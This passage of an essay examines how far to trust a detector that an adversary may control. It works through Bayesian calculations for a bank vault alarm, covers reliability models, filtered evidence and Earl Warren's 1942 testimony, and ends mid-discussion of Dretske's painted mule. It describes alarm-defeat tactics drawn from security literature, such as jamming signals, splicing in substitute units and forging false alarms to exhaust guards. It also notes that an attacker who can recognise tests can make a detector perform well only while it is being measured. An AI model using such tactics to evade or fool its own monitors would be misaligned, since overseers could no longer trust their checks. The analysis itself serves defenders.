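# Whether to trust a detector that an adversary may control

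## What a detector's report is worth when no one interferes

A detector is anything that reports whether some condition holds, such as a smoke alarm, a blood test, a weather station, an informant or a program that scans e-mail for fraud. People usually decide how far to believe a detector by how often it has been right before. That works well for a thermometer on a kitchen wall, but it can fail badly when somebody stands to gain from a wrong reading and has the means to cause one, because that person may then decide what the detector reports, whatever the facts are. This problem arises with burglar alarms, arms inspections, drug tests in sport, spies and the testing of AI systems.

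Suppose a bank's vault has an alarm, and each morning the manager checks a panel that shows whether it sounded overnight. What should she believe about whether someone broke in, and how much does that depend on who might want her to believe a particular answer?

### The vault alarm

Suppose that break-ins happen on 1 night in 100. (No real bank would survive this, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The alarm sounds on 95% of the nights with a break-in, which is its hit rate, and on 2% of the quiet nights, which is its false alarm rate. Both rates describe the alarm when nobody has touched it. A silence is a report that nothing is wrong, or no report at all where one would have expected an alarm. Over 10,000 nights the manager could expect these counts:

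| | Alarm | Silence | All nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Quiet night | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The manager's prior is the probability she gives a break-in before she looks at the panel, which is 1%. Her posterior is the probability after she takes the report into account. If the alarm sounded, only the first column applies, and 95 of its 293 nights had a break-in, so the posterior is about 32%. If the alarm stayed silent, the posterior is 5 in 9,707, or about 0.05%.

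When an alarm that catches 95% of burglars goes off, the chance of a break-in is 32%, far lower than many people expect. Quiet nights outnumber nights with break-ins by 99 to 1, so even if the alarm goes off on only 2% of quiet nights, it produces about twice as many false alarms as real ones.

The likelihood ratio gives the detector's own contribution. It is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For an alarm that is 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5. For a silence it is 0.05 / 0.98, or about 0.051. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a short form:

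posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a break-in are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 47.5 gives 47.5 to 99, which is again a probability of 32%. In a safer town, with a break-in on 1 night in 1,000, the same alarm would still multiply the odds by 47.5, but the probability of a break-in would rise to only 4.5%. Silence divides the odds by about 20 in either town, but that figure depends on the alarm missing just 5% of break-ins, which possible tampering puts in doubt.

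### What a record of accuracy measures

The vault alarm's 95% hit rate would normally come from tests. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a technical report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the procedure for microwave sensors, which fill a strip of ground with a microwave field and sound an alarm when something disturbs it. Testers cross each sector 30 times, simulating a crawling intruder, to show a hit rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. A sensor with a true hit rate of 90% would detect all 30 crossings only about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30), so a test with no misses is strong evidence against a lower rate. At the same confidence level, the vault alarm would need to detect 59 staged break-ins without a miss to support its 95% hit rate.

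Crawling is hard work, and adults as light as the required 35 kilograms are hard to find. Most sites therefore drag an aluminum sphere 30 centimeters across through the field on a sled. Bowen and colleagues recommend the sphere partly because it gives more repeatable results than people, who vary in size and skill.

This is a sound way to measure random error, the misses and false alarms that come from weather, wear and noise. Bowen and colleagues list the first seconds of hard rain, wind on a puddle and a passing flock of birds among the causes of unwanted alarms in microwave sensors. None of these depends on a burglar's plans, so their frequency last year is a fair guide to their frequency next year. An adversary, however, chooses when to act. A detector has integrity if no one has altered or chosen its reports, and one with very little random error can still have no integrity.

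More tests of the same kind do not help establish whether someone can interfere with the vault alarm. One hypothesis is that no one can; the other is that a thief can switch it off at will but has so far had no reason to. Fifty-nine successful tests, or 5,900, are equally probable under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the tests should leave the manager's suspicion unchanged.

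Tests catch tampering that is still in place when they run, such as a wire that a thief cut last month and left cut. They miss interference that starts after the test or stops while it runs. In *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, an imaginary art thief called Bruno cuts the wire from a gallery's window switch during opening hours and comes back the same evening. A weekly test would catch this only if it fell within those few hours.

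Sites run crawl tests on microwave sensors because crawling is the most promising way to get past them, so the measured hit rate already allows for one kind of evasion. But we can infer little from that rate about how well the sensors detect intruders who open the junction box.

Barni and Tondi, who have written a monograph on detection against an opponent, hold that classical detection theory no longer applies once an adversary is present, because the best design for the detector then depends on what the attacker can do. That slightly overstates the problem in the vault, where Bayes' rule still holds. But we can no longer assume that the hit rate and the false alarm rate are fixed numbers that someone can measure beforehand and then rely on. Dropping that assumption everywhere would be unworkable, since nobody can investigate every thermometer before reading it. Some trust has to come without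 proof, so it helps to know where interference could enter.

### Where an adversary can act

An adversary may leave the detector alone and change the thing it measures. French police were investigating a suspected case in April 2026, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). A trader on Polymarket, a website for betting on real events, had staked $119 that the temperature in Paris on April 15 would pass 64 degrees Fahrenheit. The sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport, which settled the bet, recorded an unusual spike, and the trader made $21,398. Users of online forums suspected that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer. Technicians from the French weather service examined the data and inspected the station, and the service's forecasting office then filed a tampering complaint, according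 to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

None of this proved tampering. But if someone did use a hair dryer, the thermometer correctly reported the temperature of the air around it, and examining the instrument alone might not have revealed a fault. The suspicious evidence came from other weather stations in the area, none of which had recorded the spike, according to the analytics firm Bubblemaps. Those stations were an independent check that the adversary could not control by the same means, since a hair dryer at one station would not warm the air at another.

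Thieves may also attack the device itself. In 2015 a gang drilled into a safe deposit company in Hatton Garden, London, and took £14 million in diamonds. According to Anderson, the ringleader had posed as a telephone engineer to tamper with the security system. Sometimes a thief can exploit the device's design without touching it. In another of Bruno's thefts, a smoke grenade sets off the fire alarm, which makes the burglar alarm ignore its body-heat sensors, as its makers intended.

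The Hatton Garden gang also jammed the alarm signal, attacking the report in transit. Cutting the line fails against a well-designed system, which treats a dead line as an alarm. In 1981, thieves in Hackensack, New Jersey, avoided this by attaching a homemade device to an external cable to keep the voltage steady while they emptied a warehouse of $1.5 million in jade and gold. Modern systems can send the controller random challenges to encrypt and return, which a substitute device cannot do without the key. Anderson has found that engineers often undermine this scheme. Some have used the controller's serial number as the key, even though it also appears on the invoice. Bruno gets the number by phoning an office junior, buys an identical unit for $200 and splices it into the line, where it keeps reporting that all is well.

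An adversary who controls which reports are passed on can mislead without falsifying any of them. Under the standard in Bowen and colleagues, a sensor's alarm does not count as a detection until security staff have assessed it. This is sensible because two thirds of the vault's alarms are false, but it would also let a bribed guard hide a real alarm by writing "fox" beside it in the log and passing on all the others faithfully. A fixed rule can also filter out reports. Anderson writes that many police forces stop sending a car to a site after a certain number of false alarms, typically three to five a year, until a keyholder has checked it. The vault's alarm produces about seven false alarms a year without interference, so a thief who knew the policy might only have to wait until the police stopped responding.

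Finally, the tests by which people judge the detector can become unreliable. Some go out of date without anyone interfering. Certifiers rate the typical bank vault to resist attack for ten minutes, but a fire crew with a modern angle grinder can get through in two. A deliberate attack on the tests is more serious. If the thief is also the maintenance man, or can tell a test from an ordinary night, he can let the alarm perform well whenever someone is measuring it, and the manager's 95% and 2% will then describe only those nights. High-value sites with capable defenders require two people to carry out maintenance and testing. Barni and Tondi point out that if a detector learns from examples, the attacker can interfere during the learning itself, which makes the attack harder to notice.

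When a detector reports nothing, it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether someone switched it off, it was faulty, or someone got around it. *Germany* (Hallam, 2026), a Deutsche Welle report, describes a theft in Gelsenkirchen in December 2025. Thieves drilled a 40-centimeter hole into a bank vault and forced open almost all of its 3,256 deposit boxes without triggering the bank's alarms. Two days passed before a fire alarm, sounding for the second time, led to the discovery. In January the regional interior minister was still asking whether someone had switched the burglar alarms off, whether they were faulty, or whether the thieves had found a way around them. The bank's computer had logged openings of the boxes from 10:45 to 14:44 on December 27. Police would not say whether the thieves had finished by then or the system had stopped recording.

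### Suppressing an alarm and forging one

An adversary wants either to suppress a detector's alarm or to forge one. Suppressing an alarm means causing silence when the condition is present, as the burglar in the vault wants to do. Forging an alarm means causing one when the condition is absent, as a bettor might want to do by using a hair dryer on a thermometer. Suppression reduces the value of silences and forgery reduces the value of alarms, so a manager who knows which one her adversary wants also knows which reports to worry about.

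But she has to look at the adversary's final aim, because forgery can be a route to suppression. *Using False Alarms to Disable Security* (Schneier, 2012) describes robbers who set off a gallery's alarm several times on a Sunday evening without going in. The guards investigated, found nothing and disabled at least one alarm, and the robbers then entered by a balcony door. In Bruno's version, the robber cuts the gallery's telephone line, hides in the bushes, and counts the guards who arrive and leave. If the numbers match, nobody has stayed behind and he has several hours to work. Anderson calls this more or less the standard way to attack a bank vault.

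### The threat model

How much the manager should fear all this depends on the adversary she has in mind. A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who the adversary is, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of attacks on image-recognition systems, divides threat models into goals, capabilities and knowledge. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also includes persistence, which separates a single attempt from a long campaign. The adversary's motive, access and knowledge, and what they would lose if caught, are the useful parts for deciding whether to believe a report.

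People can gain a motive to tamper with a detector long after it is installed. There was little reason to warm an airport thermometer until strangers began to bet on its readings, and the thermometer's earlier record, however good, dates from before the betting. Motive also leaves evidence. The winning bet in Paris was 20 times the trader's usual stake.

Access means the points an adversary can attack. With an alarm, a passer-by can get at the telephone line, a cleaner can get at the window switches, and the firm that installed it can get at nearly everything, including the tests.

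The 2026 survey grades an attacker's knowledge using the usual terms from computer security. A black-box attacker sees only what goes in and what comes out, like a thief who can watch whether the guards turn up. A gray-box attacker knows the design, and a white-box attacker has the full details, which for the vault would include the controller's key and the dates of the tests.

Many people who would cheat in secret would not risk being exposed, so the penalty for being caught matters. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010), Aumann and Lindell gave cryptographers a model of people who will cheat only if they are not caught, and suggested that much of business, finance, politics and diplomacy works this way. Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen used that model in *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (2009) to develop a method that catches cheating with a probability of 1/4 and takes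 roughly twice the work of a version without this protection. Whether 1/4 deters anyone depends on the stakes. If a cheat gains G when undetected and loses L when caught, cheating is profitable on average as long as ¾G is greater than ¼L, so the penalty has to exceed three times the gain. A bettor hoping for $21,398 would need to fear a loss of about $64,000. This calculation assumes that the cheat considers only money and weighs the odds coolly, and many burglars do neither.

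Anderson thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a device is secure without asking "secure against whom". For physical security, he borrows a scale of attackers from a US Army expert. Derek is a 19-year-old addict looking for something to sell. Charlie is an experienced burglar with seven convictions. Bruno is a professional who tampers with alarms and may have help from a cleaner. Abdurrahman, at the top of the scale, leads a dozen trained agents with a state behind them. Nuclear regulators also start with the adversary. Under guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), national authorities assess which adversaries are credible and what they could do. Operators then design their protection against the resulting description, called the design basis threat.

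Someone has to make up any threat model, which is its weakness. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* concedes that the attacker it defines is hypothetical and may have no bearing on real attackers. The head of the Gelsenkirchen bank said that his branch had met recognized technical standards and that the thieves had evaded several independent security mechanisms. Both statements may be true if the standards assumed less capable thieves. A manager whose likely thieves are Derek and Charlie can take the 0.05% figure for a silent panel nearly at face value. If Bruno has inspected the vault, the manager can rely on that figure only for nights when Bruno stays away.

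## Probability theory: what possible tampering does to an alarm and a silence

The manager cannot tell on which nights Bruno stays away, but she may have some idea how many burglars are like him. Suppose one in ten can suppress the vault's alarm and the other nine face its usual hit rate of 95%. As before, there is a break-in on 1 night in 100 and the false alarm rate is 2%.

### Suppression and forgery at the vault

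Over 10,000 nights the manager could expect 100 break-ins. In 10 of them the burglar controls the alarm, which stays silent. In the other 90 the alarm works normally and misses 5%, or 4.5 break-ins on average. The chance of silence during a break-in is therefore

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

instead of 0.05. Quiet nights do not change, because no burglar is there to interfere, so they still produce 9,702 silences and 198 false alarms. A silence now leaves a break-in with a probability of 14.5 in 9,716.5, or 0.15%, about three times the earlier figure of 0.05%. An alarm leaves it at 85.5 in 283.5, or 30%, where it used to be 32%.

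Suppression weakens a silence as evidence much more than an alarm because it prevents the alarm in 9.5 of the break-ins that would have triggered it. The number of break-ins that sound the alarm falls by only a tenth, from 95 to 85.5, while the number that don't nearly triples, from 5 to 14.5.

Suppose instead that someone leaves the vault alone but forges an alarm on 10% of quiet nights, perhaps to wear out the guards. The chance of an alarm on a quiet night rises from 0.02 to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 0.118. The manager would see 1,168 false alarms for every 95 real ones, and an alarm would mean a break-in only 7.5% of the time. A silence would be almost exactly as strong a sign of a quiet night as before.

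| | Break-in, after an alarm | Break-in, after a silence |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 32% | 0.05% |
| 10% of burglars suppress the alarm | 30% | 0.15% |
| Someone forges alarms on 10% of quiet nights | 7.5% | 0.06% |
| Both | 6.8% | 0.17% |

Although both figures are 10%, the adversary would have to suppress an alarm on only 10 nights out of 10,000 but forge one on 990. Forgery is also much easier to notice. The manager is used to an alarm every 34 nights or so, and forgery would give her one every 8. Suppression would lower her yearly count of alarms from 10.7 to 10.3, which nobody would notice.

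### Why a better sensor helps so little

She might respond by buying a better alarm. One with a hit rate of 99.9% would miss only 1 break-in in 1,000 if nobody tampered with it. But if one burglar in ten controls the alarm and silences it, the chance of silence during a break-in is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.001, or about 0.101, which is roughly a hundred times the miss rate without tampering. A better sensor cannot reduce this chance below the share of burglars who control the alarm.

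A silence from the new alarm would divide the odds of a break-in by 980 if the manager could rule out tampering. Because she can't, it divides them by just under 10, compared with just under 7 for the old alarm. Keeping the old alarm and halving the share of burglars who can suppress it would work slightly better, since the probability of silence during a break-in would then be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975.

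She also can't make up the difference by reading the panel more often. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, describe a source for which repetition works very well, the Miller-Rabin test of whether a number is prime. The test never rejects a prime, but it passes a number that is not prime with a probability of up to 1/4. Ten runs cut that error to less than one in a million, because each run makes fresh random choices. But a burglar who controls the panel at midnight still controls it at one o'clock, so ten silent readings give her no more evidence than one.

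### When silence is bad news

So far a silence has always been reassuring, if less so than before. Could it ever make a break-in more likely? Write h for the hit rate, f for the false alarm rate and s for the share of burglars in control. The alarm sounds on a fraction (1 − s) × h of the nights with a break-in and on a fraction f of quiet nights. Silence counts in favor of a break-in only if alarms are rarer on nights with a break-in than on quiet ones:

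(1 − s) × h < f, which means s > 1 − f/h

For the vault, f/h is 0.02 / 0.95, or about 0.02, so more than about 98% of burglars would have to control the alarm for silence to raise the probability of a break-in. Even if every burglar suppressed the alarm, silence would raise it only from 1% to 1.02%, because silence would be certain during a break-in and 98% likely on a night without one.

A detector's silence can be strong evidence of an attack only if the detector is rarely silent when there is no attack. Suppose the bank also keeps a dog that barks at foxes on half of all nights without a break-in, and burglars always drug it. A night without barking would then double the odds that there was a break-in.

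A second rule for testing such claims is that the average of the posteriors a report might produce, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the prior. With an untouched alarm, the manager puts the probability of a break-in at 32% on the 293 nights when it sounds and 0.05% on the 9,707 nights when it is silent. The weighted average is 1%, the same as the prior, because both figures come from counting the same 100 break-ins. So if a silence raises the probability of a break-in, an alarm must lower it. If every burglar suppresses the alarm, for example, an alarm proves that there was no break-in.

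### Earl Warren's argument

On February 21, 1942, eleven weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, testified before a congressional committee in San Francisco. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*, he called the absence of sabotage in the state since the war began "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", though many people took it to mean that nobody was planning any. Warren believed that a fifth column, an organized body of secret enemy supporters, was holding back for a date like that of Pearl Harbor. He proposed removing people of Japanese ancestry, including citizens, from the areas that the army wanted to protect.

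Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on the site Read the Sequences, uses the testimony as an example of an elementary mistake. He grants that a fifth column might delay its sabotage, but sabotage is even less likely if there is no fifth column. The absence of sabotage must therefore lower the probability that one exists. The same condition applied to the vault. If sabotage never happens without a fifth column, then f is zero, and the absence of sabotage cannot be evidence for a fifth column, however disciplined the saboteurs are.

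Yudkowsky worked from a shortened quotation, and the transcript contains a better argument. Warren went on to say that scattered sabotage would have alerted the authorities and made a real attack impossible later. That suggests three possibilities instead of two: an organized network that is waiting, sympathizers who act on their own, and no saboteurs. The figures below are invented and give each possibility the same starting probability.

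| | Before | Chance of no sabotage so far | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized network, waiting | 33% | 95% | 43% |
| Sympathizers acting alone | 33% | 30% | 13% |
| No saboteurs | 33% | 98% | 44% |

On these assumptions, Warren was right that ten quiet weeks made a disciplined network more probable. But they raised the probability that there were no saboteurs just as much, and the probability of saboteurs of any kind fell from 67% to 56%. He could reasonably have said that any saboteurs were probably well organized, but the quiet was not a reason to believe that there were any.

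The rule about averages makes Warren's position even harder to defend. If quiet raised the probability of a waiting network to 43%, an act of sabotage would have cut it to about 6%. Warren came close to accepting this when he said that sporadic sabotage would have ruled out the larger attack. Yet after a fire at an aircraft factory, he would probably not have told the committee that the danger had receded.

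His theory had also already faced something like a fair test. A network that is waiting for an attack should act when the attack comes. *Personal Justice Denied*, the report of a federal commission that reviewed the removals forty years later, records that Japan had no help from sabotage or a fifth column at Pearl Harbor. Curtis Munson, a businessman who gathered intelligence for President Roosevelt, saw the attack as a test. According to the report, he wrote, "An attack is the proof of the pudding." If a network had a 90% chance of acting on such a day, the absence of any action would divide the odds that it existed by about ten. Evidence from Hawaii could not settle the matter for California, but it was far better than weeks of quiet that both sides of the argument predicted.

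Warren also relied on another silence. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about disloyalty. None had, and he found this almost unbelievable, since Germans and Italians came forward all the time. But he had also told the committee that local officers were under orders to leave subversion to the FBI and pass on whatever they heard. According to *Personal Justice Denied*, a naval intelligence officer in southern California had built an effective system of informants among American-born Japanese and shared it with the FBI. Informants who were talking to federal agents had little reason to talk to a sheriff, so the sheriffs would probably have heard very little whether or not there was disloyalty to report.

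The government removed more than 100,000 people from the coast. In 1948 Congress stated that the record of the war contained no act of sabotage or espionage attributable to them.

### Judging a report and its source together

The vault calculation held the 10% fixed, but people usually revise their view of a source. If a stranger says something incredible, they believe the claim a little more than before and trust the stranger a little less. Philosophers have built models that make both revisions at once, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two best known.

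In the first, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, with a fixed probability a of answering yes. Let p be the prior probability of the hypothesis and r the prior probability that the source is reliable. After a yes, the two posteriors are

hypothesis: p(r + (1 − r)a) / [p(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − p)(1 − r)a]

reliability: pr / [pr + (1 − r)a]

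Suppose the bank's manager thinks the night watchman is 90% likely to be reliable, and let a be 1/2, as Bovens and Hartmann do. If he reports a break-in, the probability of one rises from 1% to 16% and her trust in him falls from 90% to 15%, so the report mainly makes her doubt him. If he reports that all is well, the probability of a break-in falls to 0.05% and her trust rises to 95%.

An adversary can exploit that last step. A watchman paid by the burglars would report every night that all was well, rather than answer at random, and in this model each report would increase the manager's trust in him. She can avoid this by setting a to zero, so that an unreliable watchman never reports a break-in. His "all is well" then leaves her trust at 90%, and the probability of a break-in falls only to 0.10%. The threat model therefore depends on a single parameter, which is easy to leave at its default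 value.

Erik Olsson's model allows for more kinds of source. Reliability can take any value from 0 to 1, where 1 is a source that is always right, 1/2 is one that might as well toss a coin, and 0 is one that is always wrong. The hearer spreads her trust over all these values. If M is the average of that distribution, a report in favor of the hypothesis gives

posterior = pM / [pM + (1 − p)(1 − M)]

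The hearer then updates her distribution over the source's reliability, giving more weight to the values that made the report more likely. *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson, 2014) derives simple rules from this. A message she expected always raises her trust in the source, and an unexpected one always lowers it. A source whose average reliability is above 1/2 moves her belief toward what it reports, and one whose average is below 1/2 moves her belief away.

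A model that allows for systematic error still relies on two assumptions that fail when an adversary controls the detector. The first is that a source is equally reliable whether the hypothesis is true or false. Vallinder and Olsson adopt this assumption for simplicity and note that it is not strictly necessary, but it is badly wrong when an adversary can suppress alarms. An alarm that every burglar could suppress would still be right on 97% of nights, because most nights are quiet. The untouched alarm is right on only 98%, so a single figure for reliability would hardly distinguish them. The second assumption is that whether a source reports at all does not depend on the truth, which leaves out an adversary who withholds a report.

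Merdes and colleagues raise a different problem, which arises when one source sends several reports. The hearer can process them one at a time, using each posterior as the next prior, or process them all together from her original priors. The two methods should agree. In the table below, one source keeps reporting a break-in, and the manager starts from the usual 1% and an average trust of two thirds. Her trust has density 2x over reliability x, as in Merdes and colleagues.

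| Reports of a break-in | Processed one at a time | Processed together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 3.9% |

If she processes the reports one at a time, the first two surprise her so much that her average trust falls to 0.41, and she then counts the third as evidence against a break-in. This is a mistake. After the first report, she should think that if there was a break-in, the source is probably good, but this method ignores that connection. It also makes the result depend on the order of the reports. Processing all the reports together is correct, but it requires her to remember every one. Merdes and colleagues point out that her revised trust then has no effect on her conclusion. Her initial trust does affect it, and that influence does not disappear as reports accumulate.

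They also simulated hearers who each processed ten reports, one at a time, from sources ranging from always wrong to always right. Hearers using either model were about as accurate as a hearer who began with the same moderate trust and never changed it. None of them coped with a source that was usually wrong. Olsson's model can represent such a source, but a hearer who begins by trusting it slightly comes to believe its consistent falsehoods and then takes the consistency as a sign of quality. Giving the hearers the true base rate of the hypothesis helped Olsson's model with bad sources. With good sources and extreme base rates (a 1% rate of break-ins is extreme), it made that model worse, because its users expected one answer so strongly that they nearly ignored the reports.

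Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model provides a way to determine a source's reliability from its reports alone when nobody can check its earlier reports against the facts. Their simulated sources made errors at random. An adversary who chooses when to mislead should be harder to learn about, and he may also adapt to how much the hearer trusts him, which is a problem that calls for game theory.

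The hearer needs evidence from another source. In the vault, she learns almost nothing about tampering from a silence alone, because 10 of 9,716.5 silences are suppressed alarms, or 0.10%, the same share as before she looked at the panel. But if she opens the vault and finds it empty, she should be 69% sure that somebody suppressed the alarm, because burglars caused 10 of the 14.5 silences during break-ins.

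*Handling Manipulated Evidence* (Baio and Corradi, 2004) works through a longer case of this kind, about a fictional shooting. A witness identifies the suspect, and the investigator begins with even odds on his guilt and even odds that someone manipulated the testimony. Baio and Corradi assume that manipulated testimony would point to the suspect exactly as often as genuine testimony does. The identification by itself therefore leaves the odds of manipulation unchanged, but it raises the probability of guilt to 63%, compared with 75% if the testimony were known to be genuine. The investigator then receives an alibi from the suspect's wife, a film from a cash machine, a doorman's account, matching bullets and a negative test for gunshot residue. Taking all the evidence at face value would make the investigator 82% sure of guilt. Allowing for possible manipulation of the witness, the wife and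 the bullets lowers that to 22%, and gives the bullets only a 14% chance of being genuine.

The inputs are made up, and the conclusion swings from 84% to 52% to 22% as the last items arrive. Still, the method shows which evidence to suspect when pieces of it conflict, provided that at least some of it was out of the adversary's reach. The investigator here assumes that the adversary did not compromise the film, the doorman or the residue test.

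### Filtered evidence

Writers on probability use the term "filtered evidence" for true reports that somebody has selected. A bribed guard produces such evidence when he passes on every alarm except the real one.

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a coin that lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, with the two possibilities equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky observes that the probability that the coin favors heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

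Each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report flips 4, 6 and 9 whatever they showed, the hearer learns that those three were heads and learns nothing about the other seven, so the odds are 8 to 1 and the probability that the coin favors heads is 8/9. If the speaker instead reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds are 8 to 128 and the probability is 1/17.

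A third speaker wants the hearer to believe that the coin favors heads. Whenever the ten flips contain at least three heads, he names three of them, picked at random. A coin that favors heads produces at least three 99.7% of the time, and a coin that favors tails does so 70% of the time, so his statement raises the probability that the coin favors heads from 50% to only 59%. The same true statement can leave that probability at 89%, 59% or 6%, depending on who makes it and why.

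The hearer should therefore condition on both what the speaker said and the fact that he chose to say it. The Monty Hall problem illustrates this. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens another door to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room, the contestant doubles her chances by switching. If he would have opened that particular door whatever was behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the prize, she should keep her door.

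All of this assumes that the hearer can reason about the speaker's method. Abram Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that this can be impossible to compute. Suppose an honest speaker may assert anything that follows from the usual axioms of mathematics, and nothing else. To model her choices consistently, the hearer has to give zero probability to her asserting anything the axioms refute, and some probability to her asserting anything they prove. Doing that for every possible statement would mean separating the provable from the refutable, and logicians have shown that no program can do this in general. A hearer who took each statement as a fact, without asking why she had chosen it, would avoid the problem.

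A manager with two or three hypotheses about her guard can do the calculation on paper, but *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (2023), a reply to Demski, describes a more everyday difficulty. Two camps of news sources each want to persuade a reader who does not know how reliable any source is. If either camp persuades him, he will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's not. His conclusion then supports the trust that led to it. A reader who revises his trust report by report, as in the simulations above, may end up siding with whichever camp he heard first.

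Yudkowsky warns against ignoring whatever an interested party says, because anybody can use that objection to dismiss any evidence they dislike. The suspicion that a speaker is holding something back is strongest when the hearer is new to the subject and has heard only one side. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own view has no reason to suppose that the opponent is hiding more of them, and still has to account for the awkward facts the opponent has produced. Filtering can also do less harm when two filters have opposite aims. Courts depend on this, since for any piece of evidence, either the prosecution or the defense has a motive to present it.

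The vault's manager would be right to ignore an alarm altogether only if alarms were as common on quiet nights as during break-ins, which would require someone to forge one on about 95% of quiet nights. If someone forges one on 10% of quiet nights, an alarm still multiplies the odds of a break-in by 8. The right response to possible tampering is nearly always to give the signal less weight, and someone who reduces the weight correctly cannot expect to do worse than by ignoring the signal.

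### Where the 10% comes from

Every figure for the vault in this section rests on the assumption that one burglar in ten can suppress the alarm. Bayes' rule converts that number into a posterior, but it cannot produce the number. Nor is it a property of the alarm that a technician could measure. Haenni and Hartmann stress that a model of a source represents what someone knows about it, which may differ from how it really behaves. Two managers with identical alarms and different knowledge of the local burglars could properly use different figures, and the conclusion depends heavily on which they use:

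| Share of burglars who can suppress the alarm | Break-in, after a silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 0.54% |
| 100% | 1.02% |

For a single night, she does not need to know the share exactly. If she thinks 0% and 20% are equally likely, she can use the average, 10%, and get the same answer.

To learn the share from experience, she would have to examine each break-in afterwards and tell a suppressed alarm from an ordinary miss. Even then, ruling out a share of 10% with 95% confidence would take 29 break-ins in a row without a suppressed alarm. At one break-in every 100 nights, that is about eight years, and the result would describe only the burglars of that period. She still has to rely on her threat model for tonight's burglars.

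## Philosophy: when an instrument may be trusted by default

The manager could check her threat model, for example by asking the police which burglars are active in the area, but then she would be relying on the police and on the telephone line to the station. Every check depends on some further source, so she has to stop somewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether she may stop at a source she has no reason to doubt, or only at one she has some reason to trust.

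### Default trust and its critics

Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals* traces the view to Thomas Reid, who published it in 1764. Burge reasons that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational being, and that rational beings normally aim at the truth. A thermometer has no aims, but its readings make sense because its makers wanted them to be accurate. That reason to trust the readings disappears once somebody else can set them.

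James Pryor defends default trust in perception. If the alarm lamp looks unlit to the manager, she has some justification for believing that it is unlit, without first having to prove that her eyes work. But she cannot tell just by looking at the lamp whether its being unlit means that the vault is undisturbed.

Crispin Wright holds that we have an unearned entitlement to assume that a few basic processes, including perception, are reliable, and that no inquiry could begin without it. He does not extend this entitlement to instruments. Titelbaum reports in *Tell Me You Love Me* that Wright thinks a driver needs evidence that her fuel gauge works before its readings can support any belief about the tank.

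Elizabeth Fricker holds that we need positive grounds for trust even when the source is a person. She thinks a hearer should assess whether a speaker is honest and competent, and should not believe him merely because nothing seems wrong. Philosophers usually make this demand because they worry about gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a random blogger. Default trust would seem to permit us to believe him as long as we knew nothing against him.

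An instrument has no demeanor to observe, so any positive grounds for trusting it must come from its history: who made it, how it has performed, who has handled it since, and whether anyone gains from a wrong reading. Most adults have such grounds for trusting a kitchen thermometer, even if they have never thought about them. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, objects that requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn from it over-intellectualizes knowledge. A child can learn the temperature from a thermometer without any opinion about thermometers. The objection seems right, but it is weaker when the person relying on the instrument is a bank manager whose job includes assessing alarms.

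Roger White argued against Pryor in 2006 that probability also gives a reason to want grounds in advance. In the vault example, where one burglar in ten can suppress the alarm, the probability of a deceptive silence (a break-in together with a silent alarm) is 14.5 in 10,000, or 0.145%, before the manager looks at the panel. After she sees a silent panel, it rises slightly to 14.5 in 9,716.5, or 0.149%. Seeing the silence can never lower this probability, because it rules out only nights on which the alarm sounded. So if she is justified afterwards in thinking that the silence is not deceptive, her justification did not come from the silence, and she must have had it already. Some of Pryor's defenders answer that probabilities do not capture what justifies what. For an alarm, though, the result is hard to reject, and it means that what she may trust by default, if anything, is her view of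 the burglars and the wiring, not the panel.

### The painted mule and the rigged gauge

In 1970 Fred Dretske described a visitor to a zoo who sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". Most people would say he knows that they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has cleverly painted. But does he know that they are not? He has not checked, and painted mules would look the same from where he stands.

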